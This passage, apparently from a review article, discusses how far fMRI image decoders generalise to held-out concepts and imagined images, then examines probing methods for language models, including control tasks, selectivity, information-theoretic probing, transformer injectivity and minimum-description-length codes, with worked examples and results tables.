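Decoders have generalised in this way, although with very simple images. Shirakawa and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which Miyawaki and colleagues trained decoders on scans of people viewing 400 random 10 × 10 grids of black and white squares. Separate decoders predicted the contrast in different parts of the grid. Together they reconstructed crosses and letters, which were not among the training patterns.

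Choosing different voxels for each feature, as the original iCNN did, can also help. Suppose that in every training image, one feature equals the sum of two others. Ridge regression will preserve this relationship in all its predictions, even for images where it is false. Predicting that feature from a different set of voxels can break the relationship. The decoder still could not predict pizza in the earlier example, because the pizza feature never varied in training.

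On Deeprecon scans, however, *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* reports that selecting voxels this way reduces error only modestly, and not at all for CLIP features. Voxel selection alone therefore probably does not explain why iCNN generalised better. iCNN's features may matter more, since they retain much more of an image's visual detail than CLIP features do.

### Held-out concepts in newer decoders

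Shirakawa and colleagues examined only two text-guided methods. In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested Brain-Diffuser and two newer decoders, MindEye2 and Brain-IT, on four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They held out twelve broad concepts, such as "animal", one at a time. They used human annotations rather than clusters to remove every image that contained the concept, even in the background.

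Besides pairwise identification, the evaluation included object recall, which is how often an object detector detected the original image's object, such as a zebra, in the reconstruction.

| Decoder | Pairwise score (CLIP), concept in training | Pairwise score, concept held out | Object recall, concept in training | Object recall, concept held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 92% | 83% | 33% | 7% |
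| MindEye2 | 93% | 84% | 44% | 10% |
| Brain-IT | 95% | 92% | 50% | 31% |

Brain-Diffuser and MindEye2 lost more than three quarters of their object recall, but their pairwise scores remained above 80%. Anyone who looked only at the pairwise scores would have missed most of the failure. Removing the same number of random images that didn't contain the concept had almost no effect, so the loss again came from the missing concept rather than the smaller training set.

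Brain-IT kept 63% of its recall, but this may not mean that it can reconstruct unfamiliar objects. Kim and colleagues removed the concept only from the data of the person they were testing. Brain-IT trained on several people together, so it had still learned from other people's responses to animals. MindEye2 had the same advantage but benefited much less.

Kim and colleagues also found a way to recover some of the loss without more scanning. They trained an encoder, which does the reverse of a decoder and predicts a scan from an image. The encoder's training data also had no scans of this person viewing the held-out concept. But the encoder started from a vision network that already represented such images well, so it only had to learn how this person's voxels relate to the network's features. They used it to predict scans for the missing images, then added the images and their predicted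 scans to the decoder's training data. Object recall rose to 27% for Brain-Diffuser, 29% for MindEye2 and 39% for Brain-IT.

Controls on one participant show that more data alone does not explain this. Correctly paired artificial scans recovered 64% of the lost object recall. The same number of artificial pairs for images without the concept recovered 2%, and pairing images of the concept with artificial scans for other images recovered 12%.

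The test scans were real, so they must have contained usable information about the held-out concept that the original decoders had not learned to extract. The improved decoders still did not achieve zero-shot prediction, because the artificial data had to include the concept.

### Classification plus hallucination

Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that text-guided reconstructions are largely a combination of classification and hallucination. On this view, the decoder assigns the scan to a category from its training data, and the generator produces a plausible picture of that category. The review by Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025) raises similar concerns about spurious predictions, but it is not independent support because all three also worked on the original study. Kim and colleagues' results do provide independent support, and they extend the evidence to newer decoders and more people.

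Classification describes well how these methods recover the subject of a picture, but it does not account for everything in the picture. The category "airplane" cannot explain why all four of Brain-Diffuser's reconstructions of the plane on the runway faced right. Kim and colleagues report that holding out a concept affected measures of low-level visual similarity far less than measures of content, so Brain-Diffuser's blurred initial guess seems to survive when the category is unfamiliar. A reconstruction of an unfamiliar object may therefore have roughly the right shapes and colours in the right places but show the wrong object.

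### Imagined images

Reconstructing what a person imagines is harder than reconstructing what they see, partly because the signal in the visual cortex is weaker. Researchers also usually train the decoder on scans of people looking at images, then apply it to scans of people imagining them.

In 2024 Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima reported reconstructing imagined natural images from Deeprecon scans. They extended iCNN by adding CLIP features and a sampling procedure meant to explore many images compatible with the scan. Their method scored about 75% in pairwise identification, compared with about 50% for iCNN.

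Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reanalysed the study using its published code. Their main objection is that the method, like iCNN, matches an image's features to the decoded ones, and the study then used the same kinds of features to score the image. When they reconstructed images from decoded CLIP features alone, the images looked very different from the targets and scored close to chance by pixel correlation, but still scored about 75% in CLIP space.

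The reanalysis also found that removing the CLIP features, the sampling procedure or both made no consistent difference on independent measures. The sampling stage changed the brightness of each pixel by only about 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The main figures in the original study came from one of the three participants, and the researchers could not get pictures of the same quality by rerunning the code.

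Koide-Majima and colleagues defend their metric in an *FAQ (English)* on their website. The FAQ is undated and does not mention the reanalysis. They argue that it was fair to score each method with the similarity measure that method was based on. They also state that they used the official iCNN code and decoded features. They had prepared an evaluation by human judges but left it out, partly because results would depend on who the judges were.

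Scoring each method by its own measure treats the methods alike, but it mostly tests whether the decoded features were right and does not show that the pictures resemble what people imagined. The 75% score is therefore some evidence that scans of imagined images contain information about their content, though perhaps not much. If ten test images formed two groups of five, a decoder that could only tell the groups apart would score about 78%.

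Pixel correlation is also an unreliable measure of likeness. Zhang and colleagues list results from the original iCNN study in which reconstructions of imagined shapes scored 52% by pixel correlation, but human judges matched them to the right shape 83% of the time. People may therefore recognise a likeness even when the pixel score is near chance. Human judgements of the disputed pictures would have been more informative than either measure.

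NSD-Imagery (Kneeland et al., 2025) provides such judgements for other methods. It includes scans of people viewing simple shapes and complex scenes, and scans of the same people imagining them.

MindEye2 scored highest on complex scenes that people had seen, at 91%, but only 65% on scenes they imagined. On simple shapes, its score fell from 76% for seen shapes to 50% for imagined ones, which is chance. Brain-Diffuser's scores fell much less, from 88% to 83% on scenes and from 72% to 68% on shapes. The shapes are unlike the photographs in the training data, so Brain-Diffuser must extract something from scans of unfamiliar images. But with only six shapes, a coarse property such as orientation could be enough to choose the right reconstruction.

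The people in the scanner were already familiar with the scenes they imagined. Five of the six were photographs they had viewed repeatedly in the main experiment, although the decoders had not trained on those photographs. The same limitation applies to every study covered by Zhang and colleagues that scored an imagined picture against a target image, because people recalled pictures they had already seen instead of making up new ones.

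## What do control tasks and selectivity measure?

A brain decoder can fall back on familiar categories from its training data. Probes on language models can take a similar shortcut because text often repeats the same words. The training data for a part-of-speech probe contain "the" thousands of times, almost always labeled "determiner". If the activations show which word the network is processing, the probe can memorize a label for each common word. It will then label the words in new sentences well, even if nothing else in the activations separates nouns from verbs.

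In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Researchers already compared probes on trained and untrained networks, but that comparison doesn't measure this directly.

### A random label for every word

A control task has the same inputs and the same possible answers as the real task, but its labels are random. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word (a "word type") one of the 45 tags at random. They drew common tags more often, so each tag was about as frequent as in the real task. A word keeps its label wherever it occurs, so if "walk" is assigned "adverb", the correct answer is "adverb" in both "they walk home" and "a long walk".

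These labels are arbitrary, so no network could have learned them in its own training. The probe can learn them only by identifying each word from its activation and memorising the label. It cannot work out the label of a word missing from its training data. The highest possible control score is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in that data, plus some lucky guesses on the rest.

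Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose the test sentences are "Dogs bark loudly" and "The bark gleams", and the word "gleams" did not occur in training. One probe can extract the part of speech from the activations but cannot identify words. Another can identify words and has stored the most common label for each, but extracts nothing else. A probe that has no basis for choosing a label guesses "noun".

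| Word | Real tag | Grammar probe | Word-list probe | Control label | Grammar probe | Word-list probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | noun | noun ✓ | noun ✓ | adverb | noun ✗ | adverb ✓ |
| bark | verb | verb ✓ | verb ✓ | noun | noun ✓ | noun ✓ |
| loudly | adverb | adverb ✓ | adverb ✓ | verb | noun ✗ | verb ✓ |
| The | determiner | determiner ✓ | determiner ✓ | verb | noun ✗ | verb ✓ |
| bark | noun | noun ✓ | verb ✗ | noun | noun ✓ | noun ✓ |
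| gleams | verb | verb ✓ | noun ✗ | determiner | noun ✗ | noun ✗ |
| Correct | | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The grammar probe has a selectivity of 100 − 33 = 67 points. The word-list probe has 67 − 83, or about −17 points.

A more powerful probe might be able both to use grammar and to memorise words. It would score 100% on the real task and 83% on the control, so its selectivity would be only 17 points, even if it used nothing but grammar on the real task. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe could have relied on memorised words, but not whether it did.

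### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that processes each sentence in both directions. They ran ELMo on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English, and used the activations from the first of its two context-sensitive layers. Their linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activation for each tag. Their multilayer probes add one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which lets them learn more complicated functions.

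They also probed for dependency edges, where the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "dogs bark", for example, "dogs" depends on "bark". The control task gives each word type one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear, meaning it scores each pair of words by combining their activations through a single learned matrix.

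These are the percentages with default settings, apart from small discrepancies due to rounding:

| Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

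On tagging, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised its score by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Almost all the extra capacity the tests could detect was capacity to memorise. Even the linear probe memorised a lot, since it got 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right.

Dependency edges are less clear-cut, because the hidden layers improved accuracy by three to five points. Hewitt and Liang think that some of ELMo's information about syntax may be out of reach for a bilinear probe. (Their text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but according to their table that figure belongs to a version with dropout.)

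Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and hidden units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes. At a rate of 40%, it slightly lowered the tagging selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer, from 4.5 to 4.1. Hewitt and Liang conclude that dropout does not reliably make multilayer probes selective. But it raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7, well above the 7.9 of the bilinear probe that they tuned by hand.

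Other restrictions worked better on multilayer probes. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised tagging selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Ten numbers can separate 45 tags, but they leave little room for the identities of thousands of words. For dependency edges, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, though accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%.

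Training on only 10% or 1% of the 39,832 sentences also made tagging probes more selective, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of arbitrary labels. But training on less data significantly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. No single setting worked in every case, so finding a selective multilayer probe took trial and error.

Hewitt and Liang also looked at the errors of ten linear probes and ten probes with one hidden layer. The multilayer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as with "rental" in "rental equipment". But they often labeled singular names ending in "s" as plural, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes combined two separate clues, that the word was a name and that it looked plural. If so, the probes made a distinction that ELMo may not encode.

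### Comparing ELMo's two layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. It was natural to conclude that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Selectivity gives the opposite order:

| Linear probe on | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo's first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
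| ELMo's second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which is closer to the input. Probes on that layer may tag slightly better because they can use the word itself as a clue.

But the second layer's real score is lower, and its selectivity is higher only because its control score is six points lower. The comparison shows that words are harder to identify from the second layer, which could explain the small difference in tagging, but not that the second layer has better information about parts of speech. In a blog post about the paper, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt writes that the result "merely reopens the question".

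The reversal is also less general than Hewitt and Liang suggest. They describe the second layer as more selective for every probe on both tasks, but the bilinear probe's selectivity on dependency edges was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

### Rules that a probe can learn

A control task has no rule to discover, so it measures only a probe's capacity to memorise. A probe that cannot store thousands of arbitrary labels may still learn a simple rule from its training data.

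If a network's activations recorded only the last two letters of each word and the word before it, a probe could still learn that words ending in "ly" are usually adverbs and that a word after "the" is often a noun. It would tag many words correctly but do badly on the control task, because many words share the same ending and preceding word. Its selectivity would be high, although the network had never grouped words into nouns and adverbs. Reducing the training data would not reveal this either, because a probe can learn such simple rules from few examples.

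Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested for another regularity that control tasks miss. A probe for sentence structure might connect "drank" with "coffee" because the two words often occur together, without using any information about grammar. To remove such clues, they replaced words in test sentences with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They took plausible English nonwords from a database, added regular endings using hand-written rules, and matched each replacement to the original word's grammatical form, so that the new sentences kept their structure but had no meaning.

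Two kinds of probe were trained on ordinary sentences and tested on both ordinary and nonsense versions. All the probes did worse on nonsense, whether the activations came from BERT, GPT-2 or RoBERTa. The score of one kind, which predicts the links in a sentence's grammatical tree, fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. It still beat the baselines, by 20.4 points in BERT's case.

The other kind of probe estimates how far apart words are in the tree. Its baseline was a fixed tree for each sentence length, made from the most common links in the training data. BERT's lead over that baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037 on a correlation measure. RoBERTa's shrank by 77%. GPT-2 did worse than linking each word to the next.

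These drops are good evidence that the probes used meaning as well as grammar, but weaker evidence about the networks. The probes never trained on nonsense, so they may have learned to depend on clues about meaning even where the activations also contained enough information about structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make this point and would have preferred to train on nonsense too, but they did not have enough invented words. The networks may also process unfamiliar words less well, just as a brain decoder may fail on random noise because the noise is unlike any recording.

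### Selectivity in larger models

Researchers still use the original word-by-word control on newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied it to 25 language models with up to 8 billion parameters, probing for inflection (such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense) and for the lexeme, the dictionary word that "walk" and "walked" share. Linear probes were usually more selective than multilayer ones, as they had been on ELMo, although there were several exceptions in Turkish.

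Inflection was easy to decode at every depth, with accuracy mostly above 90% and selectivity typically between 0.4 and 0.6. But the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model show how much selectivity can depend on the control. The last column is accuracy minus selectivity.

| Depth in Llama | Inflection accuracy | Selectivity | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 0.912 | 0.041 | 0.871 |
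| Halfway | 0.974 | 0.482 | 0.492 |
| Final layer | 0.962 | 0.497 | 0.465 |

Between the input and the middle of the network, selectivity rose by 0.441. Better decoding of inflection accounts for 0.062 of that rise. The other 0.379 (86%) came from the drop in control accuracy, as words became harder to identify. The middle layers may well contain more information about inflection, but selectivity exaggerates the difference. From the middle to the final layer, accuracy fell while selectivity rose, as also happened between ELMo's two layers.

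The lexeme results are even harder to interpret. Accuracy in early layers was 80% to 100%, but selectivity stayed close to zero. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations explain most of the early accuracy. But a word's exact form usually determines its lexeme, so a probe can solve both the real task and the control by identifying words. Its selectivity would then be low even if the network represented lexemes perfectly.

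### When the control changes

The original control can also be easier than the real task. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed twelve properties through the training of two Pythia language models. Selectivity was negative throughout training for two of them: the distance between a word and the word it depends on, and a word's depth in the grammatical tree.

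Both properties depend heavily on the rest of the sentence, whereas the control label depends only on the word, which is easy to identify. A probe that gets 50% on depth and 70% on the control would have a selectivity of −20 points, but if guessing would score 30%, the activations still contain some information about depth. Wang and colleagues found that selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training, and they advise caution where it is negative.

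They got the opposite distortion when they probed for how common short token sequences are. None of the test sequences had occurred in the probe's training data, so memorised labels were useless. The control probe's *R²* was below zero, meaning it predicted worse than the average would have. Subtracting this negative number from the real probe's score made selectivity higher than that score.

In other studies, the control may not measure memorisation at all. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, probed BERT and versions of Llama for properties such as whether a sentence's subject is a living thing. Control accuracy on that task was between 48% and 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and they concluded that their probes were highly selective. But they say only that the control labels were randomly sampled. If they drew a new label for every example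 instead of one for each word, no probe could have predicted the test labels, however much it could memorise.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control that shuffles whole sequences of labels among the inputs, rather than giving each word a fixed label. On a task that involves parity (whether a count is odd or even), average control accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of 50%, while the real probes scored almost 100%. This shows that the real probes did not succeed just by learning which labels are common at each position, but it cannot show how much they could have memorised.

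A control can still expose a misleading score. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), multilayer probes predicted an object's colour, and a prediction counted as correct if the right colour was among the probe's top ten guesses. The probes scored between 82% and 99% across six language models, but the control probes did equally well. The probes had probably learned which colours are common, which is enough to score well when ten guesses are allowed.

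Models with a selectivity of zero could still contain information about colour. The same study used each model's own output layer to convert activations directly into word predictions. The right colour was among the top ten predictions up to 73% of the time, but only 2% of the time in one model.

### Keeping test words out of training

Another way to deal with memorisation is to prevent it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied why language models are bad at counting letters, such as the "p"s in "apple". Most of the models they tested did little better than guessing among three possible counts. But linear probes on the activation at the end of the word recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often work out the answer internally and then suppress it in their last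 layers.

They argue that control tasks do not suit this experiment, mainly because no test word appeared in the probe's training data. A probe that had only memorised a count for each training word could not use those counts on the test words. They add that a token's identity does not reveal its spelling and that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise. They also mention an information-theoretic objection to control tasks in general.

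They are right that the original control would be uninformative here. With new words in the test set, its score would be near chance by design, as it was for the token sequences in Pythia. But different words can be related. If "apple" is in the training set and "apples" is in the test set, a probe could do well by recognising the shared part. Near-duplicate photographs in brain-scan datasets create a similar problem. Keeping each family of related words on one side of the split would prevent this.

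Separating the words also doesn't stop the probe from learning to count. Suppose the activation for "apple" shows that the second and third letters are both "p", but the network never adds them up. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so it could learn to do the addition itself and apply it to words it had never encountered. The high scores are strong evidence that the activations contain information about spelling, but weaker evidence that the models had already counted the letters.

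## Should a probe be simple or powerful?

Datta and colleagues trusted their letter-counting result partly because a linear probe has little capacity to memorise. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the usual probe for language models as a lightweight, typically linear classifier whose accuracy serves as a proxy for how accessible the information is. But a weak probe can miss information that a stronger one would find. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) note that researchers still disagree about whether a probe should be as small or as powerful as possible.

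### The case for simple probes

A small probe cannot store many answers. According to *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026), a probe's predictions cannot reproduce more bits of arbitrary labels than its parameters can hold. Suppose a probe can store 1,000 bits and has to fit 100,000 random yes-or-no labels. That leaves 0.01 bits per label, which is enough to get about 56% right. If the same probe gets 90% right on a real task, it must have found some regularity in the activations.

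The bound does not show that the network worked out the answer, because a short rule about word endings also fits into 1,000 bits.

The other argument for simplicity is that a simple probe can test the format of the information as well as its presence. In 2017 Alain and Bengio wrote that a deep classifier's job is to produce a final layer that a linear classifier can easily use. A linear probe then measures how close each layer is to that format. A very powerful probe would hide the differences between layers, because it could do the remaining computation itself.

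Saphra and Lopez objected in 2019 that most networks are under no pressure to make information linearly separable. If a network stores a property in some other format, a linear probe will underestimate how much the network encodes about it.

### Probing as measuring information

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the preference for simple probes altogether. They argued that the natural aim of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a label *Y* and a representation *R*:

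$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

*H(Y)* is the entropy of the label, the average uncertainty about it in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. *H(Y | R)* is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known, so the mutual information is the uncertainty the representation removes.

Nobody can calculate *H(Y | R)* directly, because that requires the true probability *p* of each label given each activation. A probe supplies its own probabilities, *q*. Its loss is the average of −log₂ *q* for the correct labels, and this loss has two parts:

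$$\text{loss} = H(Y \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The KL term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the loss is at least as large as the remaining uncertainty, and

$$I(Y;R) \geq H(Y) - \text{loss}$$

The English part-of-speech labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. BERT's activations therefore contain at least 3.38 bits of information about the part of speech, apart from sampling error. A better probe could only raise this lower bound towards the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data.

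Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task. "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" concludes that this is a false choice. A probe can predict new labels only if the representation contains information about them, so learning the task and extracting the information are the same thing.

### What the sentence already contains

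Pimentel and colleagues point out that their argument has an awkward consequence. The data-processing inequality is the theorem that no calculation on data can increase the information they contain about anything else. A network computes its activations by applying a function *g* to a sentence *S*, so the activations cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence does.

Now suppose that every sentence produces different activations. Then an inverse function, *g*⁻¹, recovers the sentence from them, and applying the inequality twice gives

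$$I(Y;S) \;\geq\; I(Y;g(S)) \;\geq\; I(Y;g^{-1}(g(S))) = I(Y;S)$$

Both ends are equal, so all the quantities between them are equal too. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. A perfect probe would measure how much an English sentence reveals about its own grammar, which is a fact about English rather than BERT. It would get the same result from a network with random weights, if that network were also invertible.

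Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT's activations are all different, because two long lists of real numbers are extremely unlikely to match exactly. Five years later, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. They showed that, with probability one, the function from prompts to last-token activations is injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce the same activation.

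The proof starts with two different prompts and treats the distance between their final activations as a function of the network's weights. The usual components of a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of falling in that set. Because there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, the same holds for all pairs at once. Finally, they show that steps of gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot map a region with volume onto a set with none.

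They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no two activations within their threshold of 0.000001. The closest pair in the final layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.62 apart.

Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt from left to right, trying tokens at each position until the network reproduces the recorded activation. It exactly recovered all 100 20-token test prompts on GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. SIPIT needs the network's weights and the activations at every position. The last activation alone identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that injectivity guarantees one correct answer but that computing it is difficult.

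The theorem does not cover BERT, which is not a decoder-only model. It also assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. An activation made of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries up to 17 bits, and there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations. Some of those prompts must therefore share an activation, although nobody is likely to come across such a pair by chance.

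Coarser rounding makes collisions easier to find. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a few with activations rounded to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits, but the activations could still take many different values.

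For ordinary prompts, then, a language model almost certainly still contains the information that was in the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. They are right about anything the prompt determines, so showing only that such information is present tells us almost nothing about the model. *Before the Choice* (2026) sensibly concludes that the aim should be to find out how a model represents, organises and potentially uses information that was already in its input. Brain scans are different because noise destroys some of the information in the stimulus, so finding that a scan contains a particular piece of it can be a real discovery.

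### Information gain

Pimentel and colleagues still saw a use for controls, but they objected to Hewitt and Liang's control task. They argued that the task's fixed labels remove the ambiguity that makes context matter, and that selectivity penalises probes for memorising, although people learn a language partly by memorising words.

Their alternative changes the representation instead of the labels. A control function *c* removes something from the representation, in this case everything except the identity of the word. The gain is the information lost in doing so:

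$$G = I(Y;R) - I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y \mid c(R)) - H(Y \mid R)$$

To estimate it, they trained one probe on BERT's activations and another on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs, and subtracted one loss from the other. They did this in eleven languages. These are some of the results, in bits, with small discrepancies due to rounding:

| Task | Entropy of the labels | Loss with fastText | Loss with BERT | Estimated gain |
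|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Basque | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| Grammatical relation, English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

For parts of speech, the gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For grammatical relations, such as "subject" or "object", it was positive in all eleven but never more than about 12%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline.

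The percentage understates BERT's contribution because it divides the gain by the entropy of the labels, and a word's identity already removes most of that entropy. For English grammatical relations, fastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty, of which BERT removed 0.55, more than half of what context could have contributed.

The negative gains are a bigger problem for the theory. True gain cannot be negative, because BERT's activations also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues explain that the probes had too little training data to extract everything. But then their estimates also depend on how easily a probe can learn from each representation, which their theory treats as irrelevant. They admit this and recommend that future work define ease of extraction rigorously.

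### Where a low loss comes from

In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction using the same mathematics. Since *H(Y | R)* equals *H(Y)* − *I(Y;R)*, a probe's loss is

$$\text{loss} = H(Y) - I(Y;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The entropy of the labels does not depend on the probe or the representation. A low loss can therefore come from a representation with a lot of information or from a probe that approximates the true probabilities well. Zhu and Rudzicz equate the latter with the probe learning the task.

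If a label has an entropy of one bit, a loss of 0.3 bits could come from a representation with 0.7 bits of information and a perfect probe, or from a representation with the full bit and a probe that is 0.3 bits worse than perfect. So Zhu and Rudzicz are right that one layer may get a lower loss than another because the probe fits it better. But Pimentel and colleagues are right on the narrower point that a good fit never makes a representation appear to have information it lacks, since the KL term can only increase the loss.

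The decomposition also connects information gain to selectivity. If selectivity uses losses instead of accuracies, it is the control task's loss minus the real task's loss, and Zhu and Rudzicz derive

$$\text{loss}_{\text{control}} - \text{loss}_{\text{real}} = I(Y;R) + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} + \text{constant}$$

The error in the estimate of information gain is also a difference between two KL terms. Both methods work well when the probe fits the real task and the control about equally closely, though nobody can measure the KL terms to check.

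The derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, but each of Hewitt and Liang's labels depends on a word that the activation usually identifies. If the activation identifies every word perfectly, it also determines every control label, and all the loss on the control task comes from the probe's failure to memorise them. Selectivity then mostly reflects how hard the labels are to memorise, which is closer to what Hewitt and Liang intended to measure than to an estimate of information.

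The experimental support for the connection is weak. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked more than 10,000 probe configurations on multilingual BERT by selectivity and by gain. They report that the two criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlated about as weakly (0.06 to 0.18), so the comparison mostly shows that none of these measures ranked probes consistently.

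### Counting bits of effort

Three proposals from 2020 make the effort of extraction part of the measure. The most intuitive, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020), treats probing as sending a message.

Alice and Bob both have a set of activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that predicts the labels well, she needs very few bits, because a label to which the probe gives probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits to send. But Bob starts without a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to give him one.

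In the online code, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a first block of *t*₁ labels without any prediction. Both of them train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With *K* possible labels, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 q_i\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid r_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

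where *qᵢ* is the probe trained on the first *tᵢ* labels and *S* is the number of blocks. A representation that lets the probe learn from few examples gives a short code.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each "yes" or "no" with equal probability. With representation A, the probe learns nothing from the first 99 labels but reaches 95% accuracy after 100. With representation B, it needs 900. The probe is calibrated in both cases, so it gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95 and is right that often. Each label before this point costs 1 bit, and each one after it costs an average of

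$$-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.286 \text{ bits}$$

The totals are

$$A:\; 100 \times 1 + 900 \times 0.286 \approx 357 \text{ bits} \qquad B:\; 900 \times 1 + 100 \times 0.286 \approx 929 \text{ bits}$$

Both representations would score 95% on an ordinary test after training. The code for B is 2.6 times as long as the code for A, and only slightly shorter than the 1,000 bits it would take to send the labels without a probe.

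The variational code counts the cost of the probe directly. Alice sends the weights, with less precision where precision matters less, and then the labels:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 q_\theta(y_i \mid r_i)$$

Here *α* is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, and *β* is the distribution after training. The KL term is the code length needed to describe the probe. It is low when few of the probe's weights need to differ from what *α* would suggest.

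Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths are given in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real online code | Control online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word layer, without context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

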